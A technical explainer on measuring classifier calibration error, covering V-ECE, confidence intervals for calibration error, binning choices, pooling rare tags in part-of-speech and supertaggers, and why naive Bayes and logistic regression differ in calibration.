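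V-ECE avoids this by fitting the correction on separate data. It divides the test set into five parts, fits a correction function to four of them, and measures how much the function improves predictions on the fifth. Each part takes a turn as the fifth, and the tester averages the results. For the squared error, the improvement is the fall in the Brier score. Correcting the predictions with the true label frequencies would reduce the score by exactly the squared calibration error. An imperfect correction function ĝ reduces it by less:

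$$\mathbb{E}[\text{improvement}]=\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p(q))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g(q)-p(q))^2\big]$$

The V-ECE estimate is therefore too low on average, by the squared error of the correction function. This shortfall will be large unless the correction function can learn the curve from the available labels.

V-ECE makes the ECE easier to estimate because the correction function only has to find whether the true frequency is above or below the prediction q, not its exact value. V-ECE multiplies each error y − q by +1 if the function raises q and by −1 if the function lowers q, then averages the results. At each q, the expected value is the absolute gap between the true frequency and q if the direction is right, and minus that gap if it is wrong.

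*V-ECE* tested 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. It replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from calibration curves that another model had learned from real outcomes, so that the true calibration errors were known. The V-ECE method estimated the squared error most accurately, significantly better than the debiased estimator. For the ECE, its default version was statistically tied with ordinary binning into 15 equal-count bins. The comparison did not include rankECE.

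Most estimators that fitted and scored the curve on the same data overestimated the ECE in 69% to 98% of trials. The versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. But V-ECE's typical estimate was 84% of the true ECE and only 37% of the true squared error, or about 61% of the RMS error. A low V-ECE score can therefore mean either that the model is well calibrated or that the correction function failed to learn its errors. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, and small errors are the hardest to estimate.

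## How certain is a measured calibration error?

A second test set of the same size would give a somewhat different calibration error, whichever estimator the tester uses. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that it would contain the true value for 95% of test sets. Nguyen and O'Connor reported an interval with every calibration error, using a simulation they call Algorithm 2. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions inside larger language-model systems, reports calibration error without an interval, although it resamples its test items to get intervals for other metrics.

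### Algorithm 2

1. Run Algorithm 1 to get each bin's average prediction q̂ᵢ and label frequency p̂ᵢ.
2. For each bin, draw a new label frequency from a normal distribution with mean p̂ᵢ and variance p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/nᵢ. Change any draw below 0 to 0 and any draw above 1 to 1.
3. Calculate the RMS calibration error from the new label frequencies and the original average predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. Report the mean of the simulated errors, plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

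The paper doesn't discuss two defects that follow from these steps. The first is that the simulation counts noise twice. Each draw adds a random amount with mean zero to p̂ᵢ, so the expected squared gap in the simulation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat q_i-\hat p_i^{\,\text{new}})^2\big] = (\hat q_i-\hat p_i)^2+\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{n_i}$$

The observed gap already includes sampling noise, which increases its square by about as much as the last term does. So for a perfectly calibrated model, the simulated squared error is about twice the measured one, and the simulated RMS error is about 1.4 times the measured one.

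If a calibrated model makes 10,000 evenly spread predictions, grouped into 50 bins of 200 (the smallest bin size that Nguyen and O'Connor used), its measured error will typically be about 0.029. The simulated errors will average about 0.041, with an interval of roughly 0.033 to 0.048, which excludes both the true error of zero and the measured value. If three or more bins are about equally noisy, the interval excludes zero however well calibrated the model is, so it can't show whether a model is compatible with perfect calibration.

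The shift is much smaller with large bins. At 5,000 pairs per bin, as in the paper's main experiments, it raises a measured error of 0.04 by at most 0.0006.

The second defect affects bins whose labels are all 0 or all 1. The variance in step 2 is then zero, so every simulation uses the same label frequency, as if the tester knew it exactly. But a tag that is correct for 1% of the words in a population has a 13% chance of never being correct in a bin of 200. Taggers produce many bins whose labels are all 0 because most tags are nearly impossible for most words.

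Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested intervals that use the same variance formula, though for measures such as accuracy. With fewer than 50 cases and a true proportion near 1, the nominal 95% intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate towards one half, did much better. For 0 true labels out of 200, it runs from 0 to 1.9%.

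Another option, called consistency resampling, is to simulate labels from the predictions instead of the observed frequencies. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) resample the predictions, draw a label for each one as if the model were calibrated, and recalculate the error. After repeating this many times, the share of simulated errors at least as large as the measured one is a p-value for perfect calibration. The method still works for a bin with no true labels, because simulating from its predictions can produce some. However, *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) found that it rejected a calibrated model too often.

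### Words from the same sentence

Algorithm 2 also treats every label as independent. The sentences in the 2015 test set average 24.1 words, and an unusual construction can cause several errors in the same sentence. Anglin gives a standard formula for the effect on the variance of an average. If each group has B members and the correlation within groups is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+\rho\,(B-1)$$

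Nguyen and O'Connor don't report a correlation for their taggers. If it were 0.05, the factor would be 1 + 0.05 × 23.1 = 2.16, and standard errors would be √2.16 = 1.47 times as large. The 33,306 words would then be about as informative as 15,500 independent ones.

This calculation applies to an average over all the words. A single bin contains only some of a sentence's words, so its standard error grows less. With six bins and four words per sentence in each, it grows by a factor of only 1.07. But the gaps in different bins tend to rise and fall together, which makes the total error more uncertain.

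Even a tiny correlation can greatly increase standard errors when groups are large. If the words of a 600-word article had a correlation of 0.005, standard errors would double. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect on accuracy scores for Anthropic's language models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that assumed independence. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

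The usual remedy is to resample whole sentences. The tester draws 1,382 sentences at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the prediction-label pairs from each. Recalculating the calibration error on many such samples shows how much it varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples groups in this way. The method also accounts for the dependence among the 47 pairs for each word, which can't be independent because exactly one tag is correct.

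If articles differ in style or subject, resampling whole articles is safer than resampling sentences, but the test set must contain enough articles. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, 95% intervals from resampling people contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people.

### Why resampling fails near perfect calibration

Resampling the test set, known as the bootstrap, accounts for dependence between words but adds a second layer of noise, as Algorithm 2 does. Debiasing the estimate doesn't solve this. The debiased estimator removes noise by multiplying the errors of different events, but a resample contains copies of the same event. The product of an error and its own copy is always positive, so on average the bootstrap puts back the noise that debiasing removed.

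In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) simulated test sets of 100 cases each. They confirmed that, for models with small calibration errors, the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time.

They trace the difficulty to squaring the gaps. Suppose we estimate θ² by squaring the average of n measurements, each with mean θ and variance 1. If θ is 0.5 and n is 10,000, the estimate is typically off by about 2θ/√n = 0.01. If θ is zero, it is off by only about 1/n = 0.0001. Similarly, estimates of the squared calibration error have much smaller random errors for a calibrated model than for a miscalibrated one. Since the measured gaps are almost never exactly zero, the bootstrap simulates a miscalibrated model even when the real one is calibrated.

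### An interval that allows for zero

Sun and colleagues instead derive the interval from a formula. For top-label calibration, let e = y − q be the error for each event. Their debiased estimate of the squared calibration error multiplies every two different errors in the same bin:

$$T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i-1}\sum_{\substack{j,k\in B_i\\ j\ne k}} e_j e_k$$

Its standard error for a miscalibrated model is σ₁/√N, where

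$$\sigma_1^2=\mathrm{Var}(g^2)+4\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

and g is the gap between the label frequency p and the prediction. The first part reflects which predictions happen to be in the test set, and the second reflects the randomness of their labels. The tester estimates both from the bins.

A 95% interval for the squared error is T ± 1.96σ₁/√N, with two changes. Near zero, the procedure adjusts the lower end so that the interval never includes negative values. It also adds zero to the interval if T is small enough for a calibrated model to produce by chance. With K equal-width bins covering 0 to 1, the largest such T is 1.645 × √(K/15)/N. Taking the square root of both ends gives an interval for the RMS error.

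For example, suppose a model's predictions are evenly spread over 20 bins, and its debiased RMS calibration error is 0.04, with about the same gap in every bin. With 10,000 cases, the 95% interval is about 0.031 to 0.047. With 1,000 cases, it is 0 to 0.060, so the same estimate is compatible with perfect calibration.

The method used to compute a confidence interval can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.52% for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data. The bootstrap interval was 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration, but the interval from their own method was 0 to 8.27%. The second interval includes zero, but this doesn't prove that the model is calibrated, since an error of 8% is also compatible with the data.

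The guarantee holds for large test sets with independent cases, a reasonably smooth calibration curve and predictions across the whole range. A tagger's words are not independent. Leaving out products of errors from the same sentence would keep this dependence from biasing T, but the standard error would still need to account for it.

### Detection power and the number of bins

Adding bins makes miscalibration harder to detect once the bins are narrow enough to reveal it. Kipnis expresses this with a signal-to-noise ratio for n cases, K bins and a binned calibration error of ε:

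$$u\approx\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2K}}$$

For the best possible test, the false-alarm and miss rates add up to about 2Φ(−u/2) in the worst case, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Quadrupling the number of bins halves u. In the earlier example with 5,000 cases, the sum is 10% with 303 bins but would be 41% with 1,212. The largest usable number of bins is proportional to n²ε⁴, so detecting an error half as large would reduce the limit from 303 bins to 18.

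The formula is for predicted distributions of continuous quantities, but the same square-root relationship holds for yes-or-no events. For a calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, the debiased squared error has a standard deviation of about √(K/15)/n. With 10,000 pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate, the measured RMS error therefore has to exceed these thresholds:

| Bins | Pairs per bin | Threshold |
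|---|---|---|
| 15 | 667 | 0.013 |
| 60 | 167 | 0.018 |
| 240 | 42 | 0.026 |

The rankECE test, which in effect uses bins of two, has a threshold of 0.055.

*Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) found a similar pattern for chi-square tests, which compare observed counts with expected ones. Across grids from 2 × 2 to 20 × 20 bins, fewer bins gave more power in almost all cases.

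Too few bins can still hide errors that alternate within a bin. Lee, Huang and colleagues found in *T-Cal* (2022) that more data doesn't help if the number of bins stays fixed. In their theory, if the slope of the calibration curve has a known limit, the best number of bins for detection is proportional to n^0.4, which grows slightly faster than the cube root of n. When the curve's smoothness is unknown, they run the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the runs.

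### Comparing two models

A tagger with a measured calibration error of 0.04 is not necessarily better calibrated than one with an error of 0.05 on the same sentences, because chance can inflate the two errors by different amounts. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore call such direct comparisons unjustified.

A lower ECE also doesn't guarantee a better result on a significance test. Lee and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct two image classifiers. Their test rejected the hypothesis that the classifier with an ECE of 0.62% was calibrated, but did not reject it for the one with an ECE of 1.13%.

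When two models are compared, a separate confidence interval for each calibration error is more informative than the errors alone. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of an image classifier, one corrected after training and one trained with a different loss function. The 90% intervals for the two versions were 4.26% to 5.99% and 6.80% to 8.43%, and the gap between them is good evidence of a real difference. If two intervals overlap, however, the models may still differ, because separate intervals don't account for both models being tested on the same cases.

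To compare two models, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each case. If the two average scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is about 30% smaller than an unpaired analysis would give. For calibration, the tester can resample the test sentences, score both taggers on the same resample with the same number of bins, and record the difference in debiased squared error. Repeating this many times gives an interval for the difference. The noise added by the bootstrap cancels only if it is similar for both taggers, so the interval is least reliable when both are close to calibrated.

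The Brier score avoids this problem because it is an ordinary average over events. If dᵢ is the difference between two taggers' squared errors on word i, and d̄ is the average over n words, Miller's formula for paired, grouped data gives

$$\text{standard error of }\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{sentences}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sentence}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) also favours scores of this kind for ranking models. A tester who needs to know which tagger's probabilities are more trustworthy should report the difference in calibration error as well.

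Comparing two taggers separately on 47 tags at a 5% significance level would show a difference on two or three tags by chance, even if the taggers were equally well calibrated on all of them. Holm's procedure, one of the corrections in *evalci*, reduces this risk by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/47, or about 0.001, the next below 0.05/46, and so on until one fails.

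## What goes wrong when there are many tags and most are rare?

Testing each tag separately requires enough words with each tag, and most tags are rare. The usual alternative is to pool the tags by putting all their prediction-label pairs into one list before binning. Nguyen and O'Connor did this in their main tagging test, which has 1,565,382 pairs, one for each combination of 33,306 words and 47 tags. Each word has exactly one correct tag, so only about 2% of the pairs have label 1.

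### Near-zero predictions dilute the error

In most of the pooled pairs, the tag is nearly impossible for the word. The tagger correctly gives these tags probabilities close to zero, and their tiny calibration gaps pull down the average error. If 2% of the pairs are off by 0.10 and the rest are exact, the RMS calibration error is √(0.02 × 0.10²) = 0.014, and the ECE is only 0.002.

The number of tags also limits the pooled ECE. A word's predicted probabilities add up to 1, and so do its labels, so the absolute gaps between them add up to at most 2. With C tags, the average gap per pair is at most 2/C, which is 0.043 for 47 tags and 0.005 for 426. If each bin held only identical predictions, a tagger that gave 100% probability to a wrong tag for every word would have an RMS error of 0.147 and an ECE of 0.043, which many readers would take as a sign of good calibration.

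In *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020) scored an ImageNet classifier separately on each of its 1,000 classes and averaged the results, which dilutes the error in the same way. The averaged ECE was 0.000442, out of a maximum of 0.002. The ECE for the classifier's first choices alone was 0.0357.

Language models have even more possible outputs. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pools the probabilities of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary. Its formula divides by the number of predicted positions instead of the number of pairs, which raises the maximum score from 2/C to 2. This makes the scores easier to read, but comparisons between models with the same vocabulary stay the same because the change multiplies all their scores by the same factor.

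Liu and colleagues pooled the tokens because most were too rare to score separately. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared one to ten times. When they varied the number of bins from 5 to 500 for two language models, the standard deviation of the pooled score was about 8% of its mean, compared with 41% and 45% for the average of separate token scores. The pooled score is more stable, but errors can still cancel out in it and go unnoticed.

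### Opposite errors cancel between tags

Suppose 4,500 pairs in a pooled bin belong to a common tag that is overconfident by 0.02, and 500 belong to rare tags that are underconfident by 0.18. The common tag has 90 fewer true labels than predicted and the rare tags have 90 more, so the bin's gap is zero.

*Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets* (Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider, 2021) reports that models are often overconfident on tags that were frequent in the training data and underconfident on rarer ones.

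Cancellation can also make a correction method look better than it is. Nixon and colleagues used histogram binning to correct an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with one set of bins for all ten classes. The pooled ECE of the classifier's first choices fell by 71%, from 0.024 to 0.007. When they calculated the ECE separately for each class and averaged the results, it fell by only 30%, from 0.030 to 0.021.

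Readers can't always tell from a score's name whether the tester pooled the classes. Nixon and colleagues define "static calibration error" as the average of scores computed separately for each class, but according to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used implementation pools the classes.

### Signed gaps sum to zero

Pooling also limits which calibration curves are possible. For each word, the predicted probabilities of all the tags add up to one and exactly one label is 1, so the differences q − y add up to zero. Adding over all the words and sorting the pairs into T bins doesn't change the total:

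$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} n_i\,(\hat q_i-\hat p_i)=\sum_{\text{words}}\Big(\sum_{\text{tags}}q-\sum_{\text{tags}}y\Big)=\sum_{\text{words}}(1-1)=0$$

Overconfidence in some bins must therefore come with an equal amount of underconfidence in others. If a tagger's first choices are overconfident by 0.05 on average, they contain 1,665 fewer correct tags than predicted. The other 1.53 million pairs must then contain 1,665 more correct tags than predicted, but if these are spread evenly, the gap is only 0.0011 per pair. A calibration curve would visibly show only the overconfidence.

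So when Nguyen and O'Connor call the HMM underconfident and the CRF overconfident over all tags, this can apply only to part of each curve.

The rule doesn't hold for a single tag, because a tagger can predict that tag too often or too rarely overall. It also doesn't hold for multi-label classifiers, which can attach any number of labels to one item. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) tested four systems that detect bird species in recordings where several birds may sing at once. Two were consistently underconfident over the pooled species and two were mostly overconfident.

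### One tag at a time

Scoring each tag separately prevents cancellation between tags, but equal-count bins work badly for a rare tag. With Nguyen and O'Connor's bin size of 5,000, the top bin of a tag's six holds 8,306 pairs. Suppose a tagger gives a rare tag a probability of 0.9 for 150 words, and 90 of them have it. The gap for those words is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the tagger correctly gives the tag a near-zero probability for all other words, the gap in the top bin is only 150 × 0.3 / 8,306, or about 0.005.

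Smaller bins recover more of the gap:

| Target bin size (β) | Pairs in top bin | Gap in top bin | RMS error for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8,306 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1,306 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 306 | 0.147 | 0.014 |
| Only the 150 words | 150 | 0.300 | 0.020 |

Even in the last row, the tag's RMS error is only 0.020, because the other 33,156 words dilute it. A single tag's ECE can't exceed its average prediction plus its frequency. Here that limit is (135 + 90)/33,306 = 0.007, so a rare tag with a low average prediction will have a low ECE however bad its probabilities are.

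This example has enough data to detect the problem. If the tagger were calibrated, the expected number of true labels among the 150 predictions would be 135, with a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.7. The observed 90 is about 12 standard deviations lower. A tester who looked only at words with a high predicted probability for this tag would see the error immediately.

Schwinger and colleagues found it surprising that their bird classifiers seemed better calibrated on less frequent species. Dilution may explain this result. If a species is present in 0.5% of recordings and its average prediction is also 0.5%, its ECE can't exceed 0.01. A model would have a low ECE on such a species even if its few confident detections were unreliable.

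*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in text classifiers. One of its datasets, MIMIC-III, consists of hospital notes labelled with medical codes. With equal-count bins, the classifier seemed worse calibrated on frequent codes, although models usually predict these better. The development set has 1,631 notes, so each of ten bins holds about 163. A code that occurs in this set applies to only nine notes on average, so all the positive predictions for a rare code usually end up in one bin with many near-zero predictions.

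Equal-width bins separate high predictions from low ones, but many of the bins hold too few predictions. On MIMIC-III, 40% of the non-empty bins held ten or fewer. On RCV1, a collection of news articles labelled by topic, 73% did.

### Leaving out the smallest predictions

A threshold reduces dilution by removing every pair with q below some value. Nixon and colleagues suggest 0.01 or 0.001. Patel and colleagues instead use each class's overall frequency as its threshold, reasoning that a class is unlikely to be correct if the model considers it less probable than usual. On ImageNet, using these class thresholds raised the average class ECE from 0.000442 to 0.0486.

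Using the threshold can change whether a correction method appears to improve or worsen calibration. Patel and colleagues also tested histogram binning with equal-width bins on ImageNet. Without a threshold, it appeared to lower the class ECE by 30%, from 0.000442 to 0.000310. With the threshold, the ECE rose from 0.0486 to 0.1344. The class ECE also depends on which threshold is chosen. For an uncorrected classifier of house-number digits, it was 0.0052 with no threshold, 0.0356 with the class frequency as the threshold and 0.0260 with a threshold of 0.5.

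Another option is to measure calibration on only a fixed number of the most probable labels. Ullah, Schultheis and colleagues (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, do this for classifiers that choose from thousands or millions of labels. For one classifier of legal documents, the calibration error on their scale was 0.05 over all labels and 9.25 over the five most probable labels for each document.

However, selecting top choices can make calibrated probabilities look miscalibrated. In an example adapted from Ullah and colleagues, a classifier gives label A a probability of 0.7 for two documents whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. Label A is calibrated because the true probabilities average 0.7. But label B has a higher probability than A for the first document, so a test of top choices includes A only for the second, where 0.7 is too high. A threshold avoids this problem because it selects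 pairs by q alone, and calibration has to hold separately at each q.

A test with a threshold misses errors below it. Suppose 1.5 million of the 1,565,382 pooled pairs fall below 0.01, with an average prediction of 0.0005 and a label frequency of 0.0015. The gap is only 0.001, but these pairs contain 2,250 correct tags where the tagger's probabilities imply 750. The difference of 1,500 is 4.5% of all the words. The zero-sum rule helps somewhat to reveal this error, since the remaining 65,382 pairs must be overconfident by the same total, or 0.023 on average. Errors in individual tags can still go unnoticed because they can cancel each other out below the threshold.

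Small probabilities can also matter most. Nixon and colleagues point out that the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 may be much more important than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301, for example when the event is a rare disease.

### Grouping tags by frequency

Kranzlein and colleagues combined a threshold with a compromise between pooling all tags and separating them. They tested two English taggers based on BERT. The first assigns 426 syntactic tags, called supertags, which describe how each word can combine with its neighbours. It was trained on 927,497 words and was 96.1% accurate. The second assigns 598 tags that describe word meanings and identify multiword expressions. It was trained on only 44,801 words and was 81.1% accurate.

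Kranzlein and colleagues consider Kumar and colleagues' marginal calibration error the ideal measure. It scores each tag in its own bins and averages the squared errors, weighting each tag by its importance. But filling five bins with 200 useful predictions each would take 1,000 predictions per tag. Kranzlein and colleagues estimate that a tag covering 1% of words would need about 100,000 labelled words, and most of their tags are much rarer.

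More than 98% of the two taggers' probabilities were below 0.0001. Kranzlein and colleagues removed those below 0.01 and sorted the rest into ten equal-count bins. Their shared marginal calibration error (SMCE) is the root-mean-square calibration error of the remaining probabilities, pooled across all tags.

The grouped version (GMCE) applies the same formula to groups of tags with similar frequency, on the assumption that such tags tend to be miscalibrated in similar ways. To form the groups, they ranked the tags by frequency in the training data and added them one at a time, starting a new group whenever the current one covered at least a fifth of the training words. For the syntactic tagger, the first of the five groups contains one noun tag that covers 22% of the words, and the last contains 382 tags.

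They then tried three correction methods: histogram binning, isotonic regression, and Kumar and colleagues' combination of a fitted function with bins. They fitted each method once for all tags and once separately for each group. The table gives the range of errors across the three methods:

| Pairs scored | Before correction | One correction for all tags | Separate correction per group |
|---|---|---|---|
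| **Syntactic tagger** | | | |
| All tags | 0.0167 | 0.0024–0.0065 | 0.0019–0.0032 |
| Most frequent group (1 tag) | 0.0183 | 0.0225–0.0286 | 0.0049–0.0254 |
| Rarest group (382 tags) | 0.0396 | 0.0276–0.0422 | 0.0114–0.0228 |
| **Meaning tagger** | | | |
| All tags | 0.0330 | 0.0086–0.0144 | 0.0110–0.0159 |
| Most frequent group (3 tags) | 0.0356 | 0.0105–0.0298 | 0.0132–0.0269 |
| Rarest group (302 tags) | 0.0553 | 0.0374–0.0534 | 0.0142–0.0153 |

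Before correction, the rarest group had the largest error in both tasks. Chance can't explain this, because with ten bins a calibrated model would have an apparent error of at most about 0.013 on the 15,854 pairs in the syntactic tagger's rarest group, and 0.029 on the 3,020 pairs in the meaning tagger's.

Pooling also hid errors for the syntactic tagger. The first and last groups contain 28,727 of the 72,373 pairs. Even if the other three groups had no error, the squared errors of these two would give an overall error of 0.020, higher than the pooled 0.0167. The overall error would still be 0.018 after subtracting the most that chance could contribute.

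A correction can improve the pooled score while making calibration worse for some groups of tags. A single histogram-binning correction lowered the syntactic tagger's overall error by 72%, from 0.0167 to 0.0047, but raised the error from 0.0183 to 0.0286 in the most frequent group and from 0.0396 to 0.0422 in the rarest.

Fitting separate corrections helped the rarest tags most. But Patel and colleagues, who introduced shared corrections, explain that a separate correction for a rare class is noisy because the class has few true labels, while a shared correction is biased by data from other classes. Sharing worked well on ImageNet, where all classes are equally common. Fitting one correction per group of tags is a compromise between the two, though errors can still cancel among the 382 tags in one group.

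The threshold also removed a large part of the output. For the meaning tagger, only 377 of the 598 tags had any probability above 0.01 in the test set, so the scores don't cover the other 221. The syntactic tagger kept an average of 1.3 tags per word, so about three-quarters of its remaining word-tag pairs were first choices. This makes its marginal calibration score closer to a test of top-label calibration. The corrected probabilities for a word no longer add up to one, because the excluded tags have no corrected probability.

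### Separate bins for positive and negative predictions

Henning and colleagues object that thresholds are arbitrary and miss labels that apply despite very low predictions. They instead keep every pair. For each label, they put predictions of at least 0.5 into up to five equal-count bins and the rest into up to five others, with at least five predictions per bin where possible. They average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin equally, and then average over labels.

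In the earlier example, the 150 words with a probability of 0.9 would fill five of the ten bins. Those five bins would each have a gap of about 0.3 and the other five a gap of about zero, so the tag would score 0.15 instead of an ordinary ECE of 0.001. The new score deliberately gives the few positive predictions half the weight, so it no longer measures the average error over all predictions.

On RCV1, the new scores showed no correlation with label frequency. The models in the main comparison also kept the same order when Henning and colleagues tried minimum bin sizes and numbers of bins of 5, 10 and 20. But bins of five are very noisy. If a calibrated model predicts a label with a probability of 0.9 only ten times, its score for that label will average about 0.06 by chance alone. The opposite problem arises when a model never predicts a label. All the bins are then negative, which is partly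 why many rare medical codes in MIMIC-III had errors near zero.

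## Are generative models worse calibrated than discriminative ones?

A generative model estimates how probable a text is under each label and then applies Bayes' rule, so a false assumption about the text distorts the label probabilities. A discriminative model makes no assumptions about how texts arise, but it can overfit its training data. Both problems cause miscalibration, but a larger training set reduces only the overfitting.

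### Counting the same evidence twice

Naive Bayes starts from the prior odds of a label and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each word. The ratio is the word's probability in texts with the label (y = 1) divided by its probability in the other texts (y = 0):

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}\prod_k\frac{P(x_k\mid y=1)}{P(x_k\mid y=0)}$$

Suppose half of the articles in a news collection are about business, and "Hong" is three times as common in business articles as in the others. An article containing "Hong" then has odds of 3 to 1 of being about business, or a probability of 0.75. If "Kong" appears in exactly the same articles, it adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by three again, to 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. Only 75% of these articles are about business, so the model is overconfident by 0.15. If the two words were instead three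 times as common in the other articles, the model would give a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.25.

*An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* describes an extreme case, in which every feature in the dataset appears twice. With even prior odds, this squares the odds for every text. If the original probabilities were calibrated, the new ones compare with the label frequencies as follows:

| Prediction with doubled evidence | Label frequency | Gap |
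|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Predictions below 0.5 are too low by the same amounts. The calibration curve is therefore flat in the middle and steep at both ends. No prediction crosses 0.5, so the predicted labels don't change, and naive Bayes can be accurate but badly calibrated.

Naive Bayes becomes more overconfident as the text gets longer. *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* (Bennett, 2000) gives evidence that its probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially with document length. If each word favours a label by an average ratio of 1.1, the odds are about 7 to 1 after 20 words and 190 million to 1 after 200. The odds grow too fast because many words in a long document repeat information from earlier ones, and the model treats each word as new evidence. More training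 data makes the estimate of each ratio more precise but doesn't fix this, because the model still multiplies all the ratios together.

The independence assumption can also make naive Bayes underconfident. For example, 30% of happy tweets might contain "great" and another 30% "awesome", while each word appears in 10% of unhappy tweets, and no tweet contains both. If happy and unhappy tweets are equally common, 75% of tweets with "great" are happy. But some versions of naive Bayes also count missing words as evidence, so the absence of "awesome" would lower the probability of happiness, even though tweets with "great" never contain "awesome". The odds of happiness become (0.3 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 2.33, or a probability of 0.70. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the words are related. Double counting is common in text because words on the same subject tend to occur together.

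### How discriminative training matches counts

Logistic regression avoids double counting because it fits all its weights jointly. If "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, and training adjusts that sum to best fit the labels.

A more general property follows from maximum likelihood, the standard way to choose the weights. Let x_ik be 1 if text i contains word k and 0 if it doesn't. The model adds up the weights of the words in the text to get a score, sᵢ = Σ w_k x_ik, and converts it to a probability, qᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ)). Training maximises the log-likelihood

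$$\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log q_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\,\big]$$

The derivative of q with respect to s is q(1 − q). The derivative of each term in the sum with respect to its score is therefore y(1 − q) − (1 − y)q, which simplifies to y − q. Changing the weight w_k affects only the texts that contain word k, so the slope of the log-likelihood in that direction is the sum of y − q over those texts. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

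$$\sum_{i\,:\,x_{ik}=1} q_i=\sum_{i\,:\,x_{ik}=1} y_i$$

The predicted number of positive labels equals the actual number for every group of training texts that share a word. If 400 training articles contain "Hong" and 300 of them are about business, the predicted probabilities of "business" for those 400 articles add up to 300. Most models also include a feature that is 1 for every text, so the average prediction over the whole training set equals the share of positive labels.

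This is weaker than calibration, which requires a match among texts with the same prediction, not among texts with the same word. For example, the prediction could be 0.9 for half of the 400 articles and 0.6 for the other half, while the label frequencies are 0.8 and 0.7. The totals would match, but every prediction would be off by 0.1.

However, the matching property does rule out one kind of miscalibration. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding them up gives

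$$\sum_i (y_i-q_i)\,s_i=0$$

If a model's probabilities were too extreme at both ends, y − q would be negative on average where the score is positive, and positive where the score is negative, so the sum would be below zero. Logistic regression therefore can't make the error shown in the table above on its own training data.

A CRF has the same property for tags. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* shows that at the maximum of the likelihood, the expected count of every feature equals its actual count in the training data. If the training text contains "book" 50 times, 40 of them as a noun, and the model has a feature for that combination, the marginal probabilities of "noun" for those 50 occurrences add up to 40. The same is true for pairs of neighbouring tags, such as an article followed by a noun. An HMM uses training counts to estimate how often each tag produces each word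 and how often one tag follows another, but the noun probabilities it then computes for "book" need not add up to 40.

### How regularisation and new data weaken the match

Exact matching isn't always possible or desirable. If a word appears only in happy tweets, the model can match the counts only by giving the happy label a probability of 1 in every tweet containing that word, which pushes the weights towards infinity. Text collections contain many such words, so most systems use regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood.

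With the common penalty Σ w_k²/(2σ²), the actual count minus the expected count for a feature is w_k/σ² instead of zero. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* gives σ² = 10 as typical for medium-sized training sets. At that value, a feature with a weight of 2 has an expected count 0.2 below its actual count. This hardly matters if the feature occurs 1,000 times, but if it occurs once, its expected count is 0.8 instead of 1. For logistic regression, the sum of (y − q)s rises from zero to Σ w_k²/σ², so the probabilities on the training data are slightly too cautious.

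On new texts, the error tends to go the other way. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression without regularisation is overconfident at every probability above 0.5, even when the logistic model is exactly right. The gap is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of training examples. Random variation in the training data makes the fitted weights too large overall and gives some features more influence than they should have. Both effects make the predictions more extreme than the label frequencies.

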